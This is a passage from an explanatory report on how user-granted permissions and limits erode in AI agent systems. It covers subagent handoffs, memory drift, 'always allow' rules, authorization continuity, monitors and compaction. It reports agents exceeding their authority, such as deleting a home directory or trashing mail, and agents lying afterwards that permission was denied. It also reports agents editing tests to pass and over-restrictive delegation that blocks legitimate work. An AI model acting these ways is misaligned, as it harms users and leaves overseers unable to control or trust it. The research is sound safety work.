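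More than 70% of losses occurred at the first handoff, where the lead agent restates the user's request. For Sol, the figure was 92%. A constant rate of loss per handoff doesn't describe this pattern well.

Xu and colleagues compare their results to an incident from July 2026. A user asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. They say OpenAI traced the problem to an agent with access to the whole filesystem, which the request had not authorised. Without the message the subagent received, we can't tell whether the limit was lost in the handoff or the subagent ignored it.

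Handoffs can also leave an agent with less authority than the user granted. In one version of the experiment, a separate agent turned the user's request into explicit rules for every tool. Each agent passed a copy of the rules to the next, and could narrow them but not widen them. Unauthorised actions disappeared, but the system blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls that the task required, and the completion rate fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. Supervisors couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need, so they withheld permissions that the user had given.

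### When each agent holds only a piece

A permission may apply to a whole record while each agent handles only part of it. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that contributes "12", another that contributes "34", and a third that joins them into the access code 1234. A checker that reads each message separately never sees the code, so it can't apply the rule about who may receive it.

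In a controlled test with 480 prohibited actions, checking the messages one at a time let 413 (86%) through, while checking them together let none through. The system completed 459 of 480 permitted actions with both methods. The researchers chose the fragments to expose this weakness, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often it occurs. When models wrote the messages themselves, an agent reassembled the forbidden record in 3 of 60 cases, though teams also completed the permitted use in only 15 of 60.

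Reading all the messages doesn't always solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues divided a record among as many agents as possible, the checker failed to connect the pieces to a known record in 19 of 168 runs, even though no field was lost in the handoffs. In those runs, the system could no longer determine which permission applied to the information.

The researchers independently varied the real permission, which the system stored as a trusted policy, and unverified claims of authority in the agents' messages. More encouragingly, actions followed the real permission, and the claims changed the outcome by less than 10 percentage points. Hu's monitors, which reacted so strongly to the bare word "authorized", had no policy to consult. An unsupported claim may therefore be dangerous mainly when the checker has no other evidence to consult.

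### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals that build on Claude) and users. Under the constitution, when Claude directs copies of itself, it acts as "an operator and/or user for each of the Claude subagents" and should treat whatever they send back as information, not instructions.

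Under this rule, authority passes down the chain but not up. If a subagent reports that the user has approved a deletion, the lead agent should weigh the report as it would weigh a document. If the lead agent tells a subagent the same thing, the subagent is hearing it from an agent it is supposed to treat as its principal. That role lets the lead agent assign work, but it doesn't establish that a person approved anything.

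Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, and to give it no more trust than the user would get. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. By analogy, a subagent could readily accept a relayed restriction but be more doubtful about a relayed permission. Operators can extend a user's permissions, but only up to their own level. Xu and colleagues apply the same principle to delegation, which in their definition may copy or narrow a user's authority but never create or widen it.

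Anthropic adds that it will probably give more detailed guidance on systems with several agents. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on LessWrong, says the constitution "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". This slightly overstates the problem, since the constitution does have a passage on subagents, though a short one.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec's core as a "Chain of Command", which gives each instruction an authority level and resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It also covers vague requests to agents, where the model should fill in details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

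Both companies rank instructions by their source, which works when the model knows the source and two instructions conflict. After a lossy handoff, the subagent often doesn't know the source and sees no conflict. The subagent asked to "pay the approved invoices" never received the manager's condition, so it has no other instruction to rank this one against. Ranking can't restore the missing condition. At most, the advice about side effects could lead the subagent to ask before it pays.

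These documents state what the companies want, but the experiments offer only partial evidence about whether models comply. In Xu's study, Sol showed restraint consistent with OpenAI's advice about side effects, but as a lead agent it regularly failed to pass on the user's limits. GPT-4o-mini, which is much older than the current rules, approved 48% of the risky actions that Hu labelled as unverified. Neither study used a Claude model as an agent or a monitor. Zhang and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but their system supplied a trusted policy, so their results don't show how a Claude subagent treats an approval it knows about only from another agent.

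## What does memory carry from one session to the next?

An agent can bring two kinds of record into a new session. One is text, such as the MEMORY.md file in which Yue's agent wrote its new rule about bulk operations. The model reads these notes and may follow them, misread them or ignore them. The other is a stored approval, which the harness saves when the user picks an option such as "always allow". The harness applies it without any input from the model.

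| | Notes | Stored approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | The model or a memory program, and sometimes the user | The harness, when the user answers a prompt or edits the settings |
| How they come back | The harness adds them all to the prompt, or searches for those that seem related | The harness compares each proposed action with the saved pattern |
| What they do | Influence what the model tries | Let a matching action run without a prompt |
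| How they disappear | The user deletes them, or a later rewrite drops them | The user removes the rule or resets all approvals |

Changing one store doesn't change the other. Anthropic says in Claude Code's documentation that instructions in a prompt or a project's instruction file "don't change what Claude Code allows". A user who tells the agent to stop publishing code without asking only adds a note. If an earlier approval for publishing is still saved, the harness will allow the publishing command whenever the model overlooks that note.

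### How a passing remark becomes a standing instruction

Suppose a user chatting about holiday reading mentions that they skim novels. A memory program might store this as "User prefers quick reviews", without the date, the occasion or the fact that the user was describing a habit, not giving an instruction. Months later, when the agent has to check a product catalogue, it searches its memory for anything about reviews and finds what looks like an instruction.

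*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 105 scenarios built to provoke this effect. Each scenario pairs a professional task with five or six unrelated memories from the user's private life. The memories come in two matched sets, one showing a trait such as impatience, thrift or self-reliance and the other neutral. In one scenario, a user who skims novels needs a large catalogue merged, and the agent must choose between "quick" and "comprehensive" validation.

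The score counts the critical settings in a tool call that change from the value the model chose without any memories to a worse one. If r_b is the share that worsen with the trait-laden memories and r_n the share with the neutral ones, the drift is

Δ = r_b − r_n

Across eight models, r_b ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, r_n from 0.05 to 0.12, and drift from 0.33 to 0.78.

These are worst cases. A language model revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens to real users. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, which suggests the scenarios don't just exploit a quirk of one model.

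Shared vocabulary explains part of the effect. When the researchers swapped in memories that showed the same trait but shared no words with the request or the tool's options, drift fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 in GPT-5.4.

Losing the occasion of a remark is only one cause of drift. In the main test, the model could read every memory in full, including the private setting it came from, and still applied the remembered preference at work. Drift also persisted with three memory programs (Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem), which often removed that setting and stored the preference as a general directive. Keeping the date and occasion with each note would let a model judge whether the note applies, but the main test suggests that many models would use it even where it doesn't.

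An experiment on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B gives a possible reason. The researchers told the model to favour a trait, such as speed, in every tool call, then told it to do the opposite, and recorded the difference in its activations. The private memories shifted the activations in the same direction as the explicit instruction. Shifting the activations back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls that had drifted. Anecdotes in memory therefore had much the same effect on this model as an order, but that doesn't show that the model attributed an order to the user. A memory could make the model more likely to favour speed without any representation of who wanted it.

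Some of the drift directly concerns authority. The self-reliance scenarios target settings that remove approval steps or make an action run automatically. An agent that changes such a setting removes a check because of an anecdote, without the user's agreement.

Dabas and colleagues also scanned the public descriptions of 6,062 tools on 288 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their model-based scanner flagged 608 tools (10%) as having settings that could drift. To check the scanner, they ran the same stress test on copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools. GPT-5.2 drifted on 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. With one flagged tool, GPT-5.2 made a new code project public instead of private, although the code fell under health privacy law.

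The 10% describes how tools are designed, not how often they go wrong. It may also be slightly low. If both samples are representative, about 840 of the tools (14%) would be open to this kind of drift, and the scanner would have passed over a third of those. The estimate of over a third is very uncertain because it depends on three cases.

Neither of the defences tested solves the problem. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered r_b from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A filter that removes irrelevant memories before the model reads them worked perfectly on the benchmark, where private life and work never overlap. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. If the filter discarded a prohibition, the agent would lose it just as it would through a bad summary.

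### What happens to notes over many sessions

A remembered permission can also change, and the memory then has to return the current version. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions in settings such as a lifestyle assistant that tracks a budget and a diet. Some facts changed along the way, and similar ones accumulated around them. They distinguish four ways for a memory to get worse:

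- Compression: the system drops details when it writes or rewrites its notes.
- Interference: the right fact is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out.
- Revision: the agent answers with a value that has since changed.
- Maintenance: an operation on the system, such as replacing its model, removes facts it had kept.

The table gives results at the end of the 50 sessions for six of the systems, all running GPT-6 Luna.

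| Memory system | Facts no longer stored (%) | Changed facts answered with an old value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the raw history) | 0 | 54 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 85 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 35 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 9 |
| Self-managed notes | 9 | 6 |
| Consolidating (rewrites its notes to fit a limit) | 97 | 4 |

The two extremes carry opposite risks for permissions. A store that keeps everything, like MemoryOS, may bring back an approval the user has withdrawn. The consolidating memory kept up with changes but lost facts that never changed, so it may lose a prohibition, which a user typically states once and never revises. Zhu and colleagues tested ordinary facts, not permissions, so applying their results to permissions is an analogy, though nothing in those results suggests these systems would treat a permission differently.

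Moving from GPT-4o mini to the stronger GPT-6 Luna cut outdated answers from 50% to 6% when the model kept its own notes, but only from 57% to 54% with naive RAG, where a search selects what the model reads. Replacing the model can also make memory worse. When the researchers swapped the model at session 30, one system that rewrote its notes lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than in a matched run without the swap. Systems that search a store of separate entries barely changed.

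Agents did worse still on questions that no single note answers, such as how many times a value had changed, even when they could see the full history. Some grants depend on this kind of calculation. To follow "Spend up to $500 in total this month", an agent needs to know how much it has already spent. If it remembers only the limit, it could exceed it through a series of purchases that each look permitted.

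These failures are hard to notice. Accuracy fell further when Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on a remembered value, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information. An agent could therefore recall an outdated approval, or one missing the word "unverified" that Hu's memory compressors often dropped, and the error might not show in its work.

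### What one "always allow" saves

Stored approvals persist unchanged, but the saved pattern can cover more than the user had in mind. The table shows what happens when a user saves approval for a terminal command, based on Anthropic's *Configure permissions* and its newer edition, OpenAI's *Rules* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

| Product | What the approval covers | Where and how long it applies | How to remove it |
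|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands that fit the pattern shown, such as "npm test *" | Future sessions anywhere in the same repository | The /permissions menu |
| Codex | Commands that begin with the saved words | The user's future runs, because the rule is in their home folder | Editing the rules file |
| VS Code with Copilot | The exact command, or any that begins with the suggested words | Future sessions on the same host, even after a restart | A menu of saved approvals, or a command that clears them all |

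The older Anthropic page describes such approvals as permanent, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentions an expiry date. By contrast, permission to edit files in Claude Code ends with the session. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, the company's command-line agent saves most approvals for one repository or folder, but applies permanent approval of a website to every session. A user could easily lose track of how long each approval lasts.

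One approval can cover more than the command that prompted it. For example, a developer might ask Codex to correct a typo on her personal website. To upload the correction to a separate branch, Codex needs to run "git push origin typo-fix", and it proposes a rule allowing any command that begins with "git push". She accepts, and Codex saves the rule in her home folder.

Three weeks later she is working in her employer's repository and asks for help tidying its history. The agent proposes "git push --force origin main", which can overwrite work her colleagues have shared. Codex splits the command into words and compares the first two with the rule. They match, so the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt.

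Nothing malfunctioned, but she consented to one upload, the system recorded permission for every upload, and the agent relied on that record. A rule that included the branch name would not have matched, because "--force" appears where the rule has "origin". A second rule requiring a prompt for forced uploads would also have helped, because Codex applies the strictest matching rule, and so would protection on the employer's server. But the saved rule contains nothing about the website, the typo or the day she approved it that could stop the match. Codex rules have an optional justification field that people can read, but it doesn't affect matching.

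The companies know about this problem. OpenAI tells users to review a suggested prefix carefully before accepting it. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing "devbox run *" would also allow a command that deletes files, because devbox is a program that runs other commands. Claude Code offers to save an approval only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. A careful user can then see the rule's scope, but she still has to imagine which future commands would fit the pattern.

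Claude Code can also save an approval as a lasting rule, while the reason for a refusal stays in the conversation, where compaction can remove it. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation has an option to approve a command and not be asked again, but its only negative option is a plain "No". If the user adds a reason, Claude Code passes it to the model as text. Claude Code would normally ask again before running the refused command, but a different command with the same effect might match an approval the user saved earlier. To prevent that, she would have to write a rule herself.

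Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals can remain usable after the situation that justified them has changed. The next section discusses when approvals should lapse.

### Permissions that spread in reported incidents

Wang and colleagues, who compiled the 695 public incidents, classify this kind of spread as "overextension of delegated authority", in which a permission given for one purpose gradually extends into broader activities. In 28 of the 44 incidents in this category, the agent was working largely on its own, and in the other 16 a person was involved at each step.

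That makes 64% of these incidents high in autonomy, compared with 35% of the whole collection. The counts can't show that autonomy makes permissions spread, because they come from two public databases of reported incidents, and Wang and colleagues draw no inference from differences between them. The collection is also incomplete. The team checked 280 of the 2,775 records that its search had passed over and found 23 that belonged, which implies about 230 missing incidents overall.

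The category is also broader than stored approvals. Besides the Copilot and Kiro cases from the first section, it includes a claim that Apple's Siri, which had permission to listen for the words "Hey Siri", recorded other conversations and passed data to advertisers. Apple paid $95 million to settle without admitting liability. None of these cases involved a saved "always allow". Kiro inherited the engineer's access when it received the task, so its authority didn't spread gradually either. The incidents show that permissions outgrow their purpose in deployed products, but they are weak evidence of how often a saved command rule is responsible.

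### What repeated prompts cost

Without stored approvals, users would have to answer the same question many times. Mistral AI writes in its coding agent's documentation that many approval prompts "are for actions you approve anyway". OpenAI says it lets Codex run common, harmless commands without approval to keep ordinary work quick, but still requires a review of riskier ones. GitLab's agent does not keep approvals after a session ends. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* sets out a plan, now on hold, to save them so that users don't have to start over each time.

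Frequent prompts can also make people less careful. Wang and colleagues warn that users can start approving requests automatically, and cite earlier research in which people assigned to check a machine's recommendations came to accept them without scrutiny. A prompt offers little protection if the user no longer reads it, so removing routine prompts could make the rest more effective.

Whether it does depends on what the saved rules cover. Let q₀ be the chance that a user properly reads a prompt when there are many of them, and q₁ the chance when stored approvals have removed the routine ones. Let c be the share of dangerous actions that the saved rules also let through. Assuming that a user who reads a prompt recognises the danger, users stop more dangerous actions with stored approvals than without them if

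(1 − c) × q₁ > q₀

For example, if a user reads 30% of prompts when there are many and 80% when there are few, saved rules improve safety as long as they cover less than 62.5% of dangerous actions. If the share read rises only from 30% to 40%, the limit drops to 25%. These percentages are illustrative, and none of the companies publishes measurements of them alongside its documentation. The inequality shows why it matters so much how broad a rule is. Approving the exact test command removes nearly as many prompts as approving everything that starts with "npm", but lets through far fewer dangerous actions.

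## When does an old approval stop covering a changed agent or task?

Even if a harness kept perfect records, with every grant genuine, unexpired and credited to the right person, an agent could still rely on a grant that no longer fits the agent or its task. Wee, an independent researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers. At first, the agent checks a live register of suppliers before every order. A later update, meant to reduce delays, makes it use the approval status stored when each supplier joined. Months afterwards, a supplier fails the company's checks and is removed from the register, but the agent still sends it a £40,000 order. The account, credentials and spending limit have not changed, but the update, which passed technical review, removed a safeguard that the permission depended on.

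A new model can cause a similar problem even if every stored record stays the same. Shen points out that a harness may depend on how the previous model behaved, such as how much it relied on its memory or how it interpreted the conditions on a goal, and the new model may treat the same record differently. The task can also change while the agent stays the same, as when a coding agent finishes testing and starts publishing.

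Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call this problem authorization continuity. They ask when an approval remains valid after a change, how much authority the agent should then have, and what limit on that authority the agent can never raise through its own actions. They propose a formal model but haven't yet tested it on real agents.

### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

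In the model, a grant sets an effect ceiling B, which contains every effect the user is willing to allow. An effect has a type and a target, such as an update to one named branch of a code repository. The agent doesn't necessarily hold all of this authority at once. Its active authority at time t is

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

where P_t^prop is the authority that the system proposes for the current step, and ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. The system can always reduce the agent's authority. To add anything, it needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies, such as a passing test. Only a new grant from the user can change B.

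The grant also contains a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that leave the grant valid. A monitor outside the agent checks each change against the list. If a change isn't on it, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within B. For example, a user who approved an agent running one company's model may not want the approval to carry over to another company's model, even with the same tools and limits.

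Giving an agent whatever authority its task currently requires is risky because those requirements depend on the agent's own plan. An attacker who altered the plan could make the task appear to need more authority, and a system that followed the plan would grant it.

Zhang and Zhang apply the same reasoning to earned autonomy, in which an agent gets more freedom after performing well. They accept this below the ceiling, since a good record may show that the agent is less likely to make mistakes. But if the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, the user should assume it can reach all of B. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an evaluation it can't run on itself.

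An agent's active permissions also tend to build up, because evidence remains available once it has been accepted. The paper suggests withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This limits the damage from an ordinary mistake, but an attacker could get the agent to regain the permission.

### Six kinds of change, and one coding agent

The model groups the changes that matter into six overlapping classes.

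| Class | Example | Why the old grant may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction, skill or lasting memory | The agent may choose its actions differently |
| Capability | A new tool, credential or network connection | The agent may be able to cause new effects |
| Delegation | A new subagent, or a new model in an existing one | An agent the user never assessed may use the permission |
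| Task or phase | From testing to deployment, or from drafting to sending | The next action may have more serious consequences |
| Trust context | Text from a web page or tool becomes a lasting instruction | An outsider may influence later actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox, approval policy or activity log | The grant may have been acceptable only with the old protection |

Whether any of these changes ends a grant depends on what the user or company wrote into it.

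Suppose a developer lets a coding agent edit one repository, run its tests locally and push changes to a branch called fix-timeout. These effects make up B. Editing and testing are active from the start, and pushing becomes active after the tests pass. Because the agent can edit the tests to make them pass, the developer should assume from the start that it could push. The envelope lists ordinary code edits, written records of the developer's own instructions, subagents with narrower permissions, and the move from testing to pushing that branch.

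**The agent saves a note.** If the developer says the project uses tabs and the agent records this, the grant continues. Suppose the agent instead reads a file recommending that contributors upload test logs to an outside website, and saves this as a rule for future work. That change isn't on the list, so the monitor suspends the grant until the developer reviews the note. The monitor can distinguish the two notes only if the harness records where each came from.

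**The agent gains a network tool.** B includes no network traffic except the push, so the agent can't use the tool under this grant. The new tool isn't on the list either, so the monitor also suspends the grant. Suspending it is sensible because a new connection can change what an existing tool does. Zhang and Zhang describe a harness that loads a network service without notifying the monitor, after which the test runner sends its output to a remote server. The monitor detects only a permitted request to run tests, but each run sends data off the machine. The developer should check the test runner before letting the agent continue, and issue a new grant if she wants it to use the network.

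The main agent starts a subagent to repair a failing test. The subagent can't have more authority than the main agent holds or the subtask allows, so it may edit and run tests but can't push. If the main agent later changes the subagent's model, the monitor has to check the list again.

**It moves from testing to release.** Pushing to fix-timeout is within the grant. Merging into the main branch or publishing a package is outside B and needs new approval, however well the tests went. The case is harder if the company's servers automatically deploy anything that reaches fix-timeout. The developer approved the push command, but running it now releases the code, so the monitor has to detect this and block the command.

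### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove a non-amplification theorem, which states that changes to an agent can't extend its protected effects beyond what the user granted. More exactly, every protected effect belongs to at least one ceiling issued by the user, under four assumptions:

- Every protected effect goes through the monitor.
- An action's real effects never exceed the effects that the monitor takes it to request.
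- All active and delegated authority stays within a ceiling issued by the user.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

For the proof, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor takes action a to request, and let Eff(S_t, a) be the effects it really has when the agent is in state S_t. The monitor admits the action only if Req(a) is within the active authority, so

Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The first step is the second assumption, the next is the monitor's check, and the last follows from the definition of P_t.

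The proof is short because it assumes a lot, and the assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The altered test runner violates the second assumption, since it sends data that the monitor doesn't account for. A fuller version of the theorem traces each subagent's authority back to a user's grant and requires every action to be authorised by a single grant. It also requires the monitor to account for everything the agent could do through a series of permitted steps. Nobody can calculate this exactly for an agent that can run arbitrary commands, so the monitor has to overestimate what the agent could do and will sometimes block harmless work.

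The chain of containments above doesn't use the transition envelope, so the theorem would still hold if someone replaced the agent's model, as long as the agent's effects stayed within B. The envelope addresses whether the user would still want this agent to have the permission, and the theorem can't show that a particular list of allowed changes is right. Two listed changes may also be harmful together, such as a new software dependency and a settings edit that jointly open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model.

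Above all, the theorem doesn't establish that a permitted action serves the principal's intent. The coding agent could delete a failing test, pass the rest and push the result. Every effect would be within B, but the developer would probably object. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks, because an agent could use one permission to read a secret and another to send it in a message.

Much therefore depends on how someone chooses the ceiling, B. If B had matched the access that Yue gave her email agent, the theorem could have held while the agent trashed her mail. A ceiling based on her instruction would have allowed only suggestions, and a monitor would have stopped the first trash command. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing B. They assume a separate judge that rejects any action outside the user's goal, but they don't build one.

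### Authority based on current evidence

A company can also recalculate an agent's authority as conditions change, instead of relying only on a list of changes that leave a grant valid. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes basing this calculation on the evidence that supports the authority. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to current conditions.

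Suppose a company tests a trading agent in ordinary markets and then lets it trade alone. During a severe disruption, the test results no longer apply, even though they are still genuine. The system might lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or restrict it to making recommendations. When suitable evidence is available again, the agent can regain authority, up to a limit the principal has set.

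The system gives each version of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. In Shajari's example, an order is approved under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. Before another program submits it, new evidence reduces the trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. A check at submission rejects the order because it still carries the old number. The approval is out of date even though neither the agent nor the written policy has changed.

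For the coding agent, a test result would then apply only to the version of the code that it tested. If the agent made another edit, it would have to rerun the tests before pushing. A transition envelope that allows ordinary edits would not by itself impose this requirement.

The approach needs a record of which conditions each piece of evidence depends on. In the supplier example, the company would have to record that the agent's purchasing authority depended on the live register. Otherwise, the system might not detect that the update was relevant to that authority. The principal's ceiling is still necessary, especially if the agent can influence the evidence.

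Shajari tested the system in simulated trading, using scenarios in which it should reduce authority, restore it or block an old order. The tests support the claim that the software follows its rules in that setting, but they don't show that a company would choose the right evidence or that the method works in other fields.

### Permissions that end with part of the job

An agent often needs a permission for only one part of a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that withdraws the permission when that part ends.

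In one example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO checks a written contract for the task and issues temporary handles, which the agent must use to read or edit that file. Once the test passes, PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent may still try to edit the file because its name remains in the conversation, but it can't without a new grant.

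PORTICO ends or extends a permission based on events outside the model, such as a test that the monitor launched or a decision from an authenticated person. The agent can't do either by claiming that it has finished a subtask. A check immediately before the action is also necessary if several operations run at once. Otherwise, the agent could start an edit with permission and finish it after PORTICO had withdrawn that permission.

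Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. The two did equally well on the tasks. After the permissions should have ended, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse them, while the other version allowed all 10. In a scripted check of late file edits, PORTICO allowed none of the six edits and the other version allowed all of them.

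The results confirm that the mechanism works in these cases, but the comparison system never withdrew permissions, so it was bound to allow their reuse. The results don't show how often an agent would try to reuse an old permission during normal work.

In another comparison, both versions enforced the same permissions, but one continued to show the agent a broad range of possible actions. Neither let a forbidden action through, but the version with the broader display blocked 84 proposals, compared with 67 for the other. Removing lapsed permissions from what the agent sees may therefore reduce attempts to use them, though the comparison covered only four episodes.

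PORTICO also depends on the quality of its contract. The agent can't finish the job if the contract omits a necessary file, and PORTICO will grant access to any unnecessary file the contract includes. PORTICO can enforce the end of a permission, but someone still has to decide what the permission should cover and which event should end it.

### The analogy with agency law

Agency law deals with a similar question when one person acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential statement of American law. Under section 3.09, an agent loses its actual authority, even if the principal hasn't revoked it, once events should lead the agent to realise that the principal "no longer would assent" to what the agent is doing.

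Under section 2.01, actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants at the time of the action. An earlier approval therefore matters but is not always decisive. In the first section's example, Yue approved deleting a sender's mail, and the sender later began emailing her invoices. A human assistant who should have realised that she would no longer agree would have no authority to delete the invoices.

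Section 3.15 adds that an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so. This resembles Zhang and Zhang's rule that being able to start another agent doesn't entitle an agent to pass on its full authority.

These rules don't directly apply to AI systems. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) also describes it as fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a chapter on agency law that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even if it serves as an intermediary. Wee reports that DeMott argued in a 2026 article that agentic AI is an instrumentality, not a common-law agent.

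The difference matters because section 3.09 relies on a judgment that an AI agent may not be able to make well. A summary may have dropped the principal's conditions, or the agent may never have received the reasons behind them. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the company can't rely on it to have a legal duty to stop. The company therefore needs its own process for deciding when authority has ended.

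Wee argues that an agent's authority to commit a business should rest on the last mandate the business expressly approved. For important uses, the business would keep a record of the agent's purpose, its limits, the safeguards behind those limits and the changes the business already expects. It would also identify the approved version of the system and a person responsible for the mandate, usually the budget holder. Any change that affected a listed safeguard would go to that person before release.

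Under this approach, a security patch or a new model that passes the same evaluations might not require another approval. Removing a supplier check, widening access to payments, changing the purchasing objective or letting another agent make purchases would require one. Wee distinguishes this from an ordinary software review, which mainly compares each release with the previous one. A series of small changes could pass every such review while moving the system far from what the business originally approved.

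A company that withdraws an agent's authority internally may still be bound by the agent's dealings with outsiders. Under Section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's text, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, for as long as a third party reasonably believes the agent is still authorised. According to Wee, DeMott suggests that similar rules may apply to an instrumentality. A company that lowers its purchasing agent's limit without informing suppliers could therefore still face a claim over an order above the new limit. Wee recommends agreeing in advance how the company will notify suppliers of such changes.

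### The cost of asking too rarely or too often

If an approval stays valid through too many changes, an agent can use authority its principal would no longer give it, but if it expires too readily, the agent repeatedly stops work or asks for approval. Zhang and Zhang compare several existing approaches on this basis. Full access for a whole session avoids interruptions but lets every later version of the agent inherit the original permission. Confirming every action keeps approval current but requires users to answer the most prompts.

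An approval tied to the agent's exact state would end whenever the agent saved a harmless note. If the approval depended only on the list of tools, the coding agent's new network tool would end it, but its note, its subagent and its move to release would not.

A simple calculation shows why the same rule shouldn't apply to every action. Let p be the chance that the principal would object to the grant continuing after a change, L the loss if it continues despite that objection, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

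p × L > c

Suppose answering a question takes £2 worth of the developer's time. If an unwanted push to a private branch would cost £100 to repair, the agent should ask when there is more than a 2% chance that she would object. If an unwanted release would cost £20,000, it should ask when that chance is above 0.01%. The same change to the agent or task could therefore require new approval for a release but not for a push.

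These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the developer reads the question and answers correctly. Frequent prompts can make that less likely. An agent that estimated p itself would be helping to decide its own authority, so it would be safer to set separate rules for routine and high-impact actions when issuing the grant.

Choosing those rules well requires measurements that aren't yet available. Zhang and Zhang propose repeating tasks with controlled changes to the agent. Researchers would record how often old grants remain active, how often the agent then exceeds them, how often harmless changes suspend them, and how often users have to approve the work again.

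## How can the weakening be detected?

The simplest test is to ask the agent what it is allowed to do, but its answer is weak evidence. Yue's agent recited her rule after breaking it. An agent can also report an approval that nobody gave.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, studied false reports with simulated tasks such as exporting data or granting access. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line of policy, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a critical action. After reading that fact, four open-weight models still took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of episodes. Some then asked for permission as though they hadn't acted yet. If the answer was no, the agent could report that "permission was denied, so I could not complete it", although it already had.

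Across 1,081 violations, 70% of final reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after the violation, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of this gap reflects the mix of models, because Muse Glimmer often asked afterwards and its reports were false about 70% of the time whether it had asked or not. After adjustment for model and task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when the agent had asked afterwards. Forgetting can't explain most of these false reports. When the researchers showed agents a true log of their actions before the report, the share of false reports among agents that had asked afterwards fell only from 80% to 71%.

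In recorded customer-service tasks, four commercial models from 2025 told the customer something false that made a change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. They did this before 26% of 227 forbidden changes and none of 667 permitted ones. The customer couldn't tell whether the statement was a wrong inference or an invention. A useful test therefore has to rely on what the agent does and on records it didn't write.

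### The same request under four conditions

A matched comparison gives a model the same request several times and changes only what the model reads beforehand. The table shows the four conditions in the broader test by Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt Yue's inbox task. Each figure is the share of answers that follow the rule. The third column is an invented example, and the last column gives real results for gpt-oss-120b on tool-use histories, with summaries written under the Pi prompt.

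| What the model reads before the request | Symbol | Invented example | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, including the rule | c_intact | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Full history that never contained the rule | c_full | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Summary of the history that contained the rule | c_comp | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | c_ub | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The condition without a rule matters because a model often does what the rule requires anyway, by habit or by chance.

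Chen measures decay, which is the violation rate after compaction minus the rate before it, on the same request:

Δ = v_after − v_before

A violation rate is 1 minus the share that comply, so decay in the invented example is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues instead measure effective retention (ER), the share of the rule's possible effect that survives compaction:

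ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

In the invented example, the score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.22. A score of 1 means the agent complies as often with the compacted history as with a freshly stated rule, and 0 means it complies no more often than if the user had never given the rule.

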